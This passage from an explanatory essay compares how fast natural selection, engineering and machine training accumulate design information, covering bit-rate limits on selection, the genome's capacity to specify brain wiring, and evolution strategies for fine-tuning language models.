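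The body may also have limited the brain's speed. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume while their electrical rhythms kept much the same frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has proposed that muscles determine the pace of these rhythms, because the proteins that contract muscles are much the same in all mammals and the brain's commands have to reach the muscles in time. If so, a mammal would have gained little from a faster brain.

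### Do the ten bits measure thinking?

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints, 10 positions each and 10 readings a second. This calculation treats each joint's position as independent of the other joints and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. Joints move together and smoothly, so the true rate must be lower.

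The result also depends on what you count. Speech carries about 39 bits a second at the level of sounds but about 13 at the level of words, according to figures quoted in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) explains that no single number is final because nobody knows the true probability of each next word. Researchers have to estimate it with a model, so the number of bits depends on the model they use. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* proposes separating what people predict in advance from what they use to correct errors, and suggests that the corrections are the better guide to mental effort. None of this changes the figure for deliberate tasks by much more than a factor of five, which is small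 next to 100 million.

The more serious problem is that the measure counts choices but not the work that goes into them. Jiang describes someone turning one face of a Rubik's cube, where the choice of turn counts but the fine control of the fingers does not. The measure also leaves out reasoning. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 30 legal moves has produced at most 5 bits, or less than 0.01 bits a second. A program that examined a billion positions in those ten minutes before picking a move would score the same. Ten bits a second is therefore a reasonable estimate of how fast people make choices that matter to a task, but a poor measure of how much they compute, and it doesn't limit how good their choices can be.

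People can't think along several lines at once. This limit matters more for the argument, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on counting bits. Psychologists find that when people have to respond to two tasks in quick succession, they delay the second response until they have dealt with the first.

### Would evolution build the same brain twice?

If evolutionary accidents shaped the brain, a second run of evolution should produce a different one. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the "tape of life" were replayed from the time of the Burgess Shale animals, about 500 million years ago, small early differences would lead to a very different set of survivors, almost certainly without humans.

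Simon Conway Morris, who had studied those same fossils, drew the opposite conclusion in *Life's Solution* (2003). He collected cases of convergent evolution, such as the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, and argued that few designs work well and that evolution keeps arriving at them. He thought that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable on a planet like ours. (Whether intelligence was in fact a lucky outcome is a separate problem, because we could only ever find ourselves on a planet where it evolved.)

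Richard Lenski's experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* is the closest anyone has come to rerunning evolution from the same starting point. In 1988 he started twelve populations from one ancestral strain. Each day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria grow on a little glucose. Every 500 generations it freezes samples that it can later revive. The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present.

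The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. All came to grow faster on glucose, by similar amounts, and their cells became larger. But after about 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on citrate and grew far denser than the rest. The other eleven still did not feed on citrate after more than 75,000 generations.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested whether that population's new ability came from a single, extremely rare mutation. If so, the frozen ancestor should have had as good a chance of evolving it as its descendants. They revived bacteria from many points in the population's history and let them evolve again. Neither 8.4 trillion ancestral cells nor 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations produced any citrate users, but bacteria from about generation 20,000 onwards sometimes did. An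 earlier mutation had evidently made the ability easier to evolve. Later work showed that the decisive step was a duplication that placed a copy of a citrate-transport gene next to a switch that is active when oxygen is present.

This is good evidence that evolutionary history can decide what a population reaches next, but the wait also depended on the conditions. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) selected more strongly for citrate use by growing *E. coli* where citrate was the main food left, and obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants within 12 to 100 generations. A design that seems almost unreachable under weak selection may be quite easy to reach under strong selection. Evolving to use a new food is also very different from evolving a brain, so these results may not carry over to brain designs.

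Birds and mammals, whose last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago, are the best natural example of brain evolution running twice from the same starting point. Crows and parrots solve problems that many monkeys find hard, although they have no layered neocortex. For decades, anatomists disagreed about whether birds and mammals had inherited their sensory circuits from that ancestor or evolved them separately.

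Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 compared the brains cell by cell. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues tracked when and where neurons form in chicks, geckos and mice. Neurons with equivalent jobs in a sensory circuit formed in different brain regions and at different times, and they switched on different genes as they matured. This suggests that the circuits evolved separately, although they now do similar work.

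The two companion papers suggest that birds and mammals evolved similar circuits separately, but partly from the same inherited kinds of cell. Zaremba and colleagues found that birds, mammals and reptiles share most types of inhibitory neuron, the kind that damps activity, while many excitatory types have diverged. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues compared the DNA sequences that switch genes on in each cell type and found that one group of bird neurons closely matches neurons from the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

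Octopuses are a more distant comparison, since their last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, as many as some dogs, and can learn to open jars. Its main learning centre spreads incoming signals over about 25 million small neurons and then gathers them onto some 65,000 large ones. Insect learning centres have a similar arrangement. But around two thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which handle much of their own movement. No vertebrate divides up the work like that, so similar ways of storing memories evolved in nervous systems with very different overall layouts.

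### What can convergence tell us?

Conway Morris's cases of convergence are ambiguous because the animals started with similar materials and faced similar demands. Birds, mammals and octopuses all inherited neurons, spikes and synapses, and even some of the genes that start an eye growing. They also all had bodies to move and feed. If their circuits are similar, those circuits may be a generally good way to think, or only the best way to arrange slow, wet cells so that an animal can find food.

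Telling these apart requires a thinker that lacks the shared constraints, and artificial neural networks provide a limited test. Networks that learn to classify photographs usually develop units in their first layer that respond to edges at particular angles, much like cells in the visual cortex. These networks have no axons and no body, so edge detection is probably a good solution for anything that has to make sense of such images. But detecting edges is about the simplest thing a visual system does, and the comparison is much harder to make for planning or abstract reasoning.

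Every evolved brain also had to keep its owner alive. In the diagrams of Solé and colleagues, artificial systems cluster where computational complexity is high and agency is low, a region that contains no animals. They define agency as a system's capacity to keep itself going by its own actions. An organism that acts badly dies, whereas a person can copy a program, pause it or restart it after a crash. No animal lineage could have passed through a stage in which the brain computed a great deal while the body starved, so natural selection could not reach that region, even if designs there might think very well.

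## How fast does natural selection accumulate design information?

Even when a series of small improvements leads to a better brain, selection takes time to accumulate them. Population geneticists measure its progress in bits. If chance alone would produce an outcome half the time and selection makes it certain, selection has added one bit. Each further bit means the outcome would have been half as likely by chance. Estimates of how much selection can add per generation range from a small fraction of a bit to thousands of bits, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how genes combine.

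### The one-bit limit

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, uses eye colour to explain what one bit of design information means. Suppose half the members of a species have blue eyes and half have brown. If selection favours blue eyes until every member has them, the species has gained one bit without any new mutation. If blue-eyed individuals survive 20% better and pass on their eye colour unchanged, the ratio of blue to brown rises by a factor of 1.2 each generation, and after about 25 generations 99% of the population has blue eyes. The species therefore gains roughly 0.04 bits per generation.

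Fixing a rare variant (spreading it to the whole population) adds more. If one individual in a thousand carries it, chance alone would fix it one time in a thousand, so selection adds $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1957 that the number of deaths this takes doesn't depend on how strong selection is, because stronger selection finishes sooner but kills more individuals in each generation. For organisms with one copy of each gene, the total number of deaths in this example is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, times the population size.

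Haldane's cost and the information gained are the same quantity in different units, since dividing the cost of 6.9 by $\ln 2$ gives about 10 bits. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, used this to estimate how fast selection accumulates information. A population that doubles each generation and then loses half its members to selection gains at most one bit per generation. Kimura thought that selection was normally weaker and that a typical species gained about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that at that rate higher animals have gained about 10<sup>8</sup> bits since the Cambrian began, some 500 million years ago.

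In 1995, Worden derived a similar limit for species that reproduce sexually. If each pair has $N$ offspring and the population stays the same size, an average of two survive to breed, so selection can add at most about

$$\log_2\frac{N}{2}\ \text{bits per generation}$$

Selection can add at most one bit per generation if each pair has four offspring, and at most three bits if each pair has sixteen. Real gains are smaller, because many deaths have nothing to do with genes. All of an animal's traits also share this total, so Worden expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. A species can briefly exceed the limit by recovering a trait it had lost. If moles had switched off eye growth but kept the genes for it, their descendants could regain eyes within a few generations.

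### MacKay's model

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. He modelled a genome as $G$ positions, each holding a good version (1) or a bad one (0), and defined an individual's fitness as its number of good versions. Each generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives.

Without sex, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. Each child is a copy of one parent with a few mutations, so two good versions that arise in different families can't come together. Sex removes this obstacle:

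1. At first, each position is good or bad at random. The average individual has $G/2$ good versions, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt G/2$.
2. Selection removes the lower half of the population. For a bell curve, this raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or $0.4\sqrt G$.
3. The survivors have good versions at different positions. Their children inherit a mixture, and some have more good versions than either parent.
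4. This restores much of the spread that selection removed, so the next round raises the average by a similar amount.

With 100 million positions, the first round corrects about 4,000 of them in the average individual. Worden complains that MacKay never properly defines information, and he has a point, because a correct position is not the same as a bit of selection. Chance could almost have shifted 4,000 positions out of 100 million, so the shift amounts to less than one bit. But as the gains accumulate, selection in MacKay's model fixes nearly all the good versions in about $2.5\sqrt G$ generations. That is 100 million bits in 25,000 generations, or an average of 4,000 bits per generation.

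The model starts with both versions of every position already present, so there is no delay while a useful mutation arises. It also lets genes separate easily, whereas neighbouring genes on a real chromosome usually pass to the child together, so a good version can be stuck beside a bad one. *Limits to the rate of adaptive substitution in sexual populations* (2012) suggests that in some organisms the speed of adaptation depends mostly on the amount of recombination, and only weakly on the supply of mutations or the strength of selection.

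### Do the effects of genes add up?

Worden objects mainly to the assumption that fitness is a sum. A protein works only if it folds correctly, and nobody can predict how it folds by adding up the effects of its parts. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails, however good the others are. A brain circuit needs cells of type A to connect to type B and avoid types C and D. In such cases fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero.

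However, a product is a problem only when one of its factors can fall close to zero. If every good version of a gene multiplies the number of offspring by 1.01, an individual with more good versions is still always fitter, and selecting the fitter half gives MacKay's result again. His argument works only if a version that helps in one individual usually helps in others too.

For many traits, the effects of genetic variants do add up. Height and intelligence test scores both depend on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect, and adding up these effects predicts fairly well how much relatives resemble each other. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note that whole-genome studies find this pattern for many traits. MacKay also assumed only that effects add up for small changes to an organism that already works.

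So MacKay's model is reasonable for adjustments to an existing brain, such as slightly enlarging a region. Worden's objection is much stronger for a new circuit whose parts are useless until the others are in place. The computer scientist Chris Watkins makes the related point in his slides *Precision of adaptation* that sexual populations can take in information much faster than asexual ones, but only if the information is spread over many positions in the genome.

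### A 40-bit trait

Worden also uses an example to show how slow selection is. In it, a new sense organ, perhaps a detector of electric fields in a fish, takes 40 bits to specify and gives its owner 20% more offspring. The chance that a random fish has all 40 bits right is 2<sup>-40</sup>, about one in a trillion. The organ therefore has to evolve in stages, say ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2% more offspring.

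Four bits are right by chance in one fish out of sixteen. With a 2% advantage, the descendants of these fish need about 130 generations to make up half the population, and then the next stage can begin. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, which gives

$$\frac{40\ \text{bits}}{1{,}300\ \text{generations}}\approx 0.03\ \text{bits per generation}$$

Worden leaves out the time each improvement takes to appear, and including it would make the process slower still. He says he can't think of any way sex could speed up the spread of an improvement once it exists.

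The stages don't have to come one after another, though. If each of the ten improvements helps on its own, all ten can spread at the same time in different families, and sex then brings them together. The organ would then take about 130 generations, and the rate would be ten times higher. If the second stage is useless without the first, it can't spread until the first has, and Worden's figure is about right. Even then, the same species can improve its liver and its immune system at the same time.

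*There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) uses this kind of parallel progress to answer the claim that mutation and selection have not had enough time to produce present-day life. It compares evolution to guessing a word. Someone who has to guess all the letters of a ten-letter word at once faces 26<sup>10</sup> possibilities, about 141 trillion. If the guesser keeps every correct letter and guesses only the others again, the word takes about 74 rounds on average. For $L$ letters from an alphabet of $K$, the number of rounds falls from around $K^L$ to around $K\ln L$.

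They apply this to a genome of 20,000 genes, each of which needs one improvement that has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing per round. Getting every improvement in the same round would take 40<sup>20,000</sup> rounds, a number with more than 32,000 digits, while keeping each improvement as it appears takes about 390. A round is roughly a year, since their figure of 1 in 40 comes from the number of mutations in a million births a year.

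The calculation covers only the wait for improvements to appear, so it doesn't show that evolution can rebuild an animal in four centuries. It leaves out the time improvements take to spread and the many useful mutations that die out by accident while they are still rare. It also assumes that each gene can improve regardless of what the others are doing, which is close to MacKay's assumption. The calculation refutes the argument that evolution had to find everything all at once by chance, but we can't use it to estimate how long a new brain circuit takes to evolve.

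### A bound for any population

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that doesn't depend on how genes combine. They compare the probability of every possible state of a population under selection with its probability under chance alone, and count the difference, $D$, in bits. In one generation, $D$ can rise by at most

$$\Delta D\le k\,N\,C,\qquad C=\sum_g x_g\,w_g\log_2 w_g$$

Here $N$ is the population size, $x_g$ is the share of the population with genome $g$, and $w_g$ is the expected number of offspring of individuals with that genome, relative to the average. The factor $k$ is 1 for asexual species and 2 for species in which selection acts on both parents. $C$, the cost of selection, measures how unequally individuals reproduce. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, as in MacKay's model, $C$ is one bit.

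The older limits are roughly $C$. The new one is $N$ times larger, or $2N$ times larger when both parents are selected. For MacKay's model with 10,000 individuals, the new limit is 20,000 bits per generation, so his average of 4,000 is within it.

Strong selection falls far short of this bound. Suppose one individual in a population of 100 carries a new mutation and only its offspring survive. The mutation takes over in a single generation. That adds $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, but $C$ is also 6.6 bits, so the population gains only one bit of information per bit of $C$. Hledík and colleagues explain that most of the selection goes into making the mutation spread unnaturally fast, which has no effect on the final result. Kimura and Worden left out random genetic drift, so they found this low ratio in every case.

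When selection is weak, drift mostly determines which versions spread, and selection only shifts the odds. Weak selection can gain up to $N$ bits per unit of cost, and one early death can shift the odds slightly at thousands of positions at once. In one simulation, 40 individuals had 1,000 positions each, and the better version at a position raised the number of offspring by 1%. The better version ended up present about two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance alone. That is 0.088 bits per position, or 88 bits across the genome, which the population maintained at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation.

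The limit of one bit per generation therefore holds for asexual populations, and is a fair guide where selection is strong or improvements have to come in a fixed order, but it is not a general law. Real populations may stay far below the new upper bound. With 10,000 breeding individuals and $C=0.03$, the bound would allow 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues, who made this calculation, think that much information is unlikely to have accumulated, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have undone earlier gains.

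### How much information has selection stored?

A population also has to preserve the information it has gained, because copying errors constantly damage that information. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) tried to use this to derive a limit on how much information the whole genome can maintain. About one DNA letter in 100 million changes each time the genome is copied. He reasoned that if removing each harmful change takes one death, a mammal can maintain no more than 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes.

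When Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check this, it gave a different answer, and he added a note advising readers not to cite the calculation. Work by Hledík and colleagues shows why the calculation was wrong. Strong selection, which removes each bad mutation as soon as it appears, maintains about $\ln 2/\mu$ bits per unit of cost, where $\mu$ is the mutation rate. For humans that is about 70 million bits, close to Yudkowsky's number of letters. Weak selection with recombination can maintain up to about $N/\mu$ bits, where $N$ is the population size. For a population of 10,000 that is 10<sup>12</sup> bits, far more than a genome has room for, so copying errors alone don't set a limit of 25 megabytes.

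Measuring how much information selection has stored is harder. The obvious method is to count the positions in the genome where a change is harmful and allow two bits for each, since DNA has four letters. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, report that at least 7% of the human genome meets this test. That comes to about 49 megabytes, or the text of about 80 English books.

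They then show that the counting method can greatly overestimate how much information selection has accumulated. In one standard model, every position affects what every other position does. A random genome of 5 million letters improves by single mutations until it reaches a local optimum, where no further single mutation helps. On average, this takes only about 17 changes. A change at any position would then do harm, so the counting method gives 10 million bits. But selection has changed at most about one letter in 300,000, and the rest of the sequence is as random as it was at the start.

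The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had raised a similar objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Suppose a program grows mostly at random, and its author can correct only a limited number of bits. Far more of the finished code than those bits may be useful, because the chosen bits work together with the random ones. Likewise, the amount of a genome that matters can be much larger than the amount of information that selection puts into it.

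Peck and Waxman propose measuring information by prediction instead. Suppose you know how well every possible organism would reproduce in some place. The information is how much better you could guess what lives there if you also knew that natural selection had been at work. This measure applies to bodies and behaviour as well as DNA, so in principle it could be used for a brain, but nobody has the data to do that yet.

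### Ten million bits for a brain

Worden roughly estimates how much design information brains have accumulated. Animals have had brains for a little over 500 million years, or about 100 million generations by his count. If brains gained a tenth of a bit per generation, the design of any animal's brain contains at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, which is less than most phone photos.

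He offers the tenth of a bit only as an illustration, and the calculation assumes the flat limit of about one bit for the whole animal. Without that limit, the only firm ceiling is the size of the genome. Kimura estimated 10<sup>8</sup> bits for all the improvements in higher animals since the Cambrian. If a tenth of those went to the brain, it would also have about 10 million bits. But Kimura made the same kind of assumption about selection, so his estimate is hardly independent support.

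The human brain grew rapidly over about the last 2 million years. Worden counts this as 10,000 generations, which must be a slip, since each would last 200 years. At 25 years each, there were about 80,000:

| Bits per generation for the brain | Added in 80,000 generations | Share of 10 million bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,000 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 80,000 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 240,000 | 2.4% |

He concludes that new design makes up at most a few percent of the human brain, and that since our common ancestors with other primates, the brain has mostly grown by adding more of the same circuits, with few new kinds.

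The theory doesn't prove this. At a tenth of the 600 bits per generation in the example by Hledík and colleagues, selection would have added 4.8 million bits over the same period, nearly half of Worden's total. His conclusion is still plausible, because those 80,000 generations are less than a thousandth of the roughly 100 million over which brains have been evolving. Human ancestors would have had to gain information dozens of times faster than earlier animals to add more than a few percent. Human and chimpanzee DNA also differ at only about one letter in a hundred where the two can be lined up, and most of those differences probably have no effect.

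A few percent of new design could still make a very large difference to ability. A small genetic change might be enough to make the embryonic cells that produce neurons divide one extra time, which would double the number of neurons in the brain. The number of bits selection had to specify is therefore a poor guide to how much cleverer the animal became.

Worden also uses his limit to argue against a theory, associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky, that the ability to build sentences inside sentences arose in a single event less than 200,000 years ago. He calculates that if the change needed 24 bits, the chance that anyone in a breeding population of 10,000 had it was only about 1 in 2,000. But that is the chance for one generation, and there have been about 8,000 generations in 200,000 years. If each generation were an independent chance, the event would be quite likely. The calculation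 therefore does little to support his preferred account, that language developed gradually from abilities other primates already had, though that account may well be right.

### Why genes can't list the brain's connections

The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses. To list them, the genome would have to name a target for each one among about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, which takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or nearly 37 bits. The full list needs

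$$10^{14}\times 37\approx 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

A list of every synapse's target would hold about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can, even if every letter of the genome described the brain. Most neurons connect to others nearby, which shortens the list. But if each synapse had only 10,000 possible targets, specifying one would still take about 13 bits, and the list would be 200,000 times too long for the genome.

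The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, by contrast, has a nervous system small enough that its genes could in principle specify every connection. The worm has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses. Identifying one of 302 target neurons takes a little over 8 bits, so listing the target of every synapse takes about 58,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds some 200 million. The wiring is in fact much the same from one worm to the next.

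A large brain has to grow from rules that apply to many cells at once. Genes make cells divide and turn into particular types. Growing axons follow chemical trails towards their targets, and when an axon arrives, molecules on the surfaces of its cell and the target cell help determine whether they connect. Suppose a brain has 3,000 types of neuron. A table of which types may connect to which would have 9 million yes-or-no entries. The genome could hold hundreds of such tables, and one would fit even within Worden's 10 million bits. A single entry can govern billions of synapses. Genes don't store such a table, but it illustrates how much a short set of rules can specify.

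Rules like these leave most of the details open. Chance determines some of them, and even identical twins have differently wired brains. Learning determines many of the others by strengthening useful connections and pruning many of the rest. Cannell's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> bits for the brain's memory is far more than the genome could supply. To store that much in 20 years, a person would have to take in about 1.6 million bits every second, which is close to older estimates of what one eye sends to the brain. People surely don't keep that much, so a large part of the detail is probably random or repetitive.

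Selection therefore had to find a way of growing a human brain that could learn, rather than specify each connection, and the genetic information this requires fits in less than 750 megabytes. Engineers face the same choice between specifying a mind and letting it learn, and some have trained networks through a compressed "genome". Gradient descent mostly adjusts the strengths of connections, which in animals depend largely on each individual's growth and experience.

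## Do engineering and machine training search faster than evolution?

Brains and AI systems both result from two processes, one that sets the design and one that adjusts the connections. Before comparing speeds, we have to decide which process in brains corresponds to which process in AI systems.

### Which processes correspond?

Steven Byrnes, the physicist who disputed Cannell's figures for wires, pairs them like this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021):

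| Brains | AI systems |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Engineers' research |
| Genome | Code for the network and its training |
| Learning within a life | Training |
| An adult's thinking | The trained network at work |

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) popularised a rival analogy, in which gradient descent corresponds to natural selection because both are automatic searches that can produce something able to think. Byrnes doubts that human-level AI will arise that way, because automatic search is best at finding programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but they work by fairly simple principles, so people can design them.

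This distinction is less clear for language models. Given a few examples in a prompt, a model can often pick up the pattern and continue it, although its weights stay the same. Gradient descent produced that ability, much as natural selection produced animals' ability to learn. Byrnes doubts that this is the right kind of learning for general intelligence, and Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, objects to calling it learning because nothing in the model changes permanently. Training also starts from random weights, whereas a newborn animal already has working circuits. Training therefore corresponds best to learning within a life, but it also has to do some of what evolution did for animals.

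In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope uses a similar pairing to explain that evolution was so slow because most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, and then selection slightly changes the genes. Pope calculates that if human culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

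That figure treats one generation of selection as equal to one update in one brain. This is doubtful, since selection tests a whole population, and estimates of the information it adds per generation range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits. But culture is clearly much faster than selection, since people went from stone tools to computers with little change to their brains.

Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, also treats research on architectures as a counterpart to evolution, but thinks more of it should be automated. Evolution took nearly 4 billion years to produce a brain that can learn a great deal in a few years, about a billion times as long, so he suspects that researchers neglect the evolutionary part. But he admits that human designers still usually do better than evolutionary algorithms.

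### One gradient or one score

The cleanest way to compare gradient descent with mutation and selection is to give them the same problem. Suppose a network has $n$ weights and its error is

$$L(w)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i^2=\frac{r^2}{2}$$

where $r$ is the distance from the best setting, at which every weight is zero. The gradient for each weight is then $w_i$ itself. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent multiplies every weight by 0.9, which multiplies the error by 0.81. It removes 99% of the error in 22 steps, however many weights there are.

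To get the gradient, the computer runs the network forwards, then works backwards from the error layer by layer, reusing its intermediate results. This backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward runs and gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. Each step therefore takes about as much computation as three forward runs, and the 22 steps take about as much as 66.

Now change all the weights at random, by a total distance $s$, and keep the result only if the error falls. The error changes by

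$$\Delta L = r\,s\cos\theta+\frac{s^2}{2}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the random step and the direction that leads straight away from the best setting. With many weights, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the useful one. The typical size of $\cos\theta$ is about $1/\sqrt n$, or a thousandth for a million weights. The first term can therefore help only a little, while the second always hurts, so the step has to be very small.

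At the best step size, about $1.2\,r/\sqrt n$, roughly 27% of trials succeed, and an average trial removes a fraction $0.4/n$ of the error. Removing 99% takes about $11.4n$ trials:

| Weights | Gradient descent | Mutation and selection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66 runs | about 1,100 runs |
| 1 million | 66 runs | about 11 million runs |
| 7 billion | 66 runs | about 80 billion runs |

This example makes gradient descent look faster than it usually is, because the error curves equally in every direction. Real networks have some steep directions and many shallow ones, and need far more than 22 steps. The example also understates the speed of natural selection. A population runs many trials at once, and sexual reproduction combines the successful ones, which is why the number of generations in MacKay's model grows only with the square root of the number of positions.

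Gradient descent also works only when the error changes smoothly with the weights. Nobody can calculate the gradient of an animal's number of offspring with respect to its genes. Engineers can't use a gradient to decide whether to add a new kind of layer, either. The huge advantage in the table therefore applies to training but not to the search for architectures.

### Training language models by random trial

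Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used random search to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, even though that arithmetic seems to rule it out for any large network. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task.

An evolution strategy makes $N$ copies of a network, adds random noise to the weights of each, and scores them. It then moves the original by the average of the noise, weighted by the scores:

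$$\Delta w=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, $Z_i$ is how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the average, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Despite the name, no copy survives to the next round. Copies that score below average also contribute, by pushing the network away from their noise.

Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues used 30. They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and compared it with reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model on a reward. These are some of their results, as percentages of puzzles solved:

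| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

In this task, reinforcement learning also gets only a score for each complete answer and has to estimate a gradient by sampling many answers, so the result doesn't mean that random trials beat exact gradients. Still, by the arithmetic above, 30 copies should have made almost no progress.

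Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, suggest that only a few directions matter. In the quadratic example, the best update from $N$ copies removes about $N/n$ of the error. With 30 copies and 7 billion weights, removing 99% of the error would take about a billion updates. If the error depended on only 1,000 directions, each update would remove about 3%, and about 150 updates would remove 99%. Real fine-tuning runs of this kind take a few hundred updates.

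Earlier work supports this. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan et al., 2020) found that adjusting a model with hundreds of millions of weights along only 200 random directions gave 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task. Liang and colleagues did not measure the curvature of their newer models directly, so nobody knows how many directions matter in them.

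Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that for much of a training run, all 30 copies scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. Noise of that size damages every copy, but some less than others, and those differences still show which way to move the original. The researchers also tried moving it toward only the best of the 30 copies, with the step scaled down to the size of a normal update. This is closer to natural selection, and it worked, but not as well as averaging all of them.

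The averaging leaves a lot of noise. For $n$ weights, the irrelevant part of an update is about $\sqrt{n/N}$ times as long as the useful part, so an update to a network with 7 billion weights moves it about 15,000 units in useless directions for every unit of progress. This works only because most directions barely affect the task.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a study that linked the larger updates of evolution strategies to losses of ability on other tasks. Liang and colleagues also saw the reward peak and then fall as noise built up, although this happened with reinforcement learning too. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls applying evolution strategies directly to large language models ineffective and unstable. It restricts the search to a small set of directions already known to reduce the error.

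Search speed also depends on how much each trial reveals. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that one pair of copies has been enough when the score is fine-grained, while right-or-wrong scores often seem to need about 30.

Training from scratch is much harder. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model this way with populations of up to 1,048,576. The largest population gave a lower error than a conventional network trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data per step, but used about 180 times as much chip time. The two networks had different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. A population of two did far worse. Small populations evidently suffice for fine-tuning because gradient descent has already trained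 the model.

Evolution, too, mostly modifies animals that already work. If only 1,000 directions mattered in the quadratic example, mutation and selection would need about 11,400 trials instead of 80 billion. That is still about 170 times what gradient descent needs, but counting every weight, or every letter of a genome, may make selection look much less efficient than it is.

### How designers save time

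Engineers can't use gradients to choose an architecture, but they can predict how a design will behave before building it. Pope quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, which says the company predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. Natural selection has no equivalent of these smaller training runs, because every variant has to live as a complete animal.

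Engineers also borrow from unrelated designs. Byrnes notes that the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, and AI researchers now use the transformer, a network architecture from machine translation, for images and proteins. Evolution sometimes borrows too. *evolution is dumb and slow right* points out that bacteria can take in DNA that already worked in other bacteria, and *Arc*, a gene that mammals need to form lasting memories, descends from a virus-like piece of DNA. But such transfers are rare in animals, and an engineer can look for a useful part on purpose.

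Keeping earlier results makes further borrowing possible. Pezzulo and Levin compare innovation to cooking, where dough becomes bread and bread becomes an ingredient in other dishes, so each result multiplies the options. They think life has used this principle better than AI has. Genes accumulate, but engineers can also keep code, data, failed experiments and the trained network.

A network is worse at keeping old knowledge when it learns something new. Erden describes how training on a second task often destroys what the network learned from the first. Developers can prevent this by mixing in old examples, but they have to store more of them as the system learns more. In practice they often train a new model from scratch, so much of what carries over is in the code, the data and the engineers' knowledge.

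Finally, engineering cycles are short. A small experiment can finish within hours and a new commercial model takes months, while a human generation takes about 25 years. At one new model every three months, engineers complete a hundred rounds in one human generation. Each round tests far fewer variants than a generation of a large population does, but people choose those variants deliberately.

### AlphaEvolve

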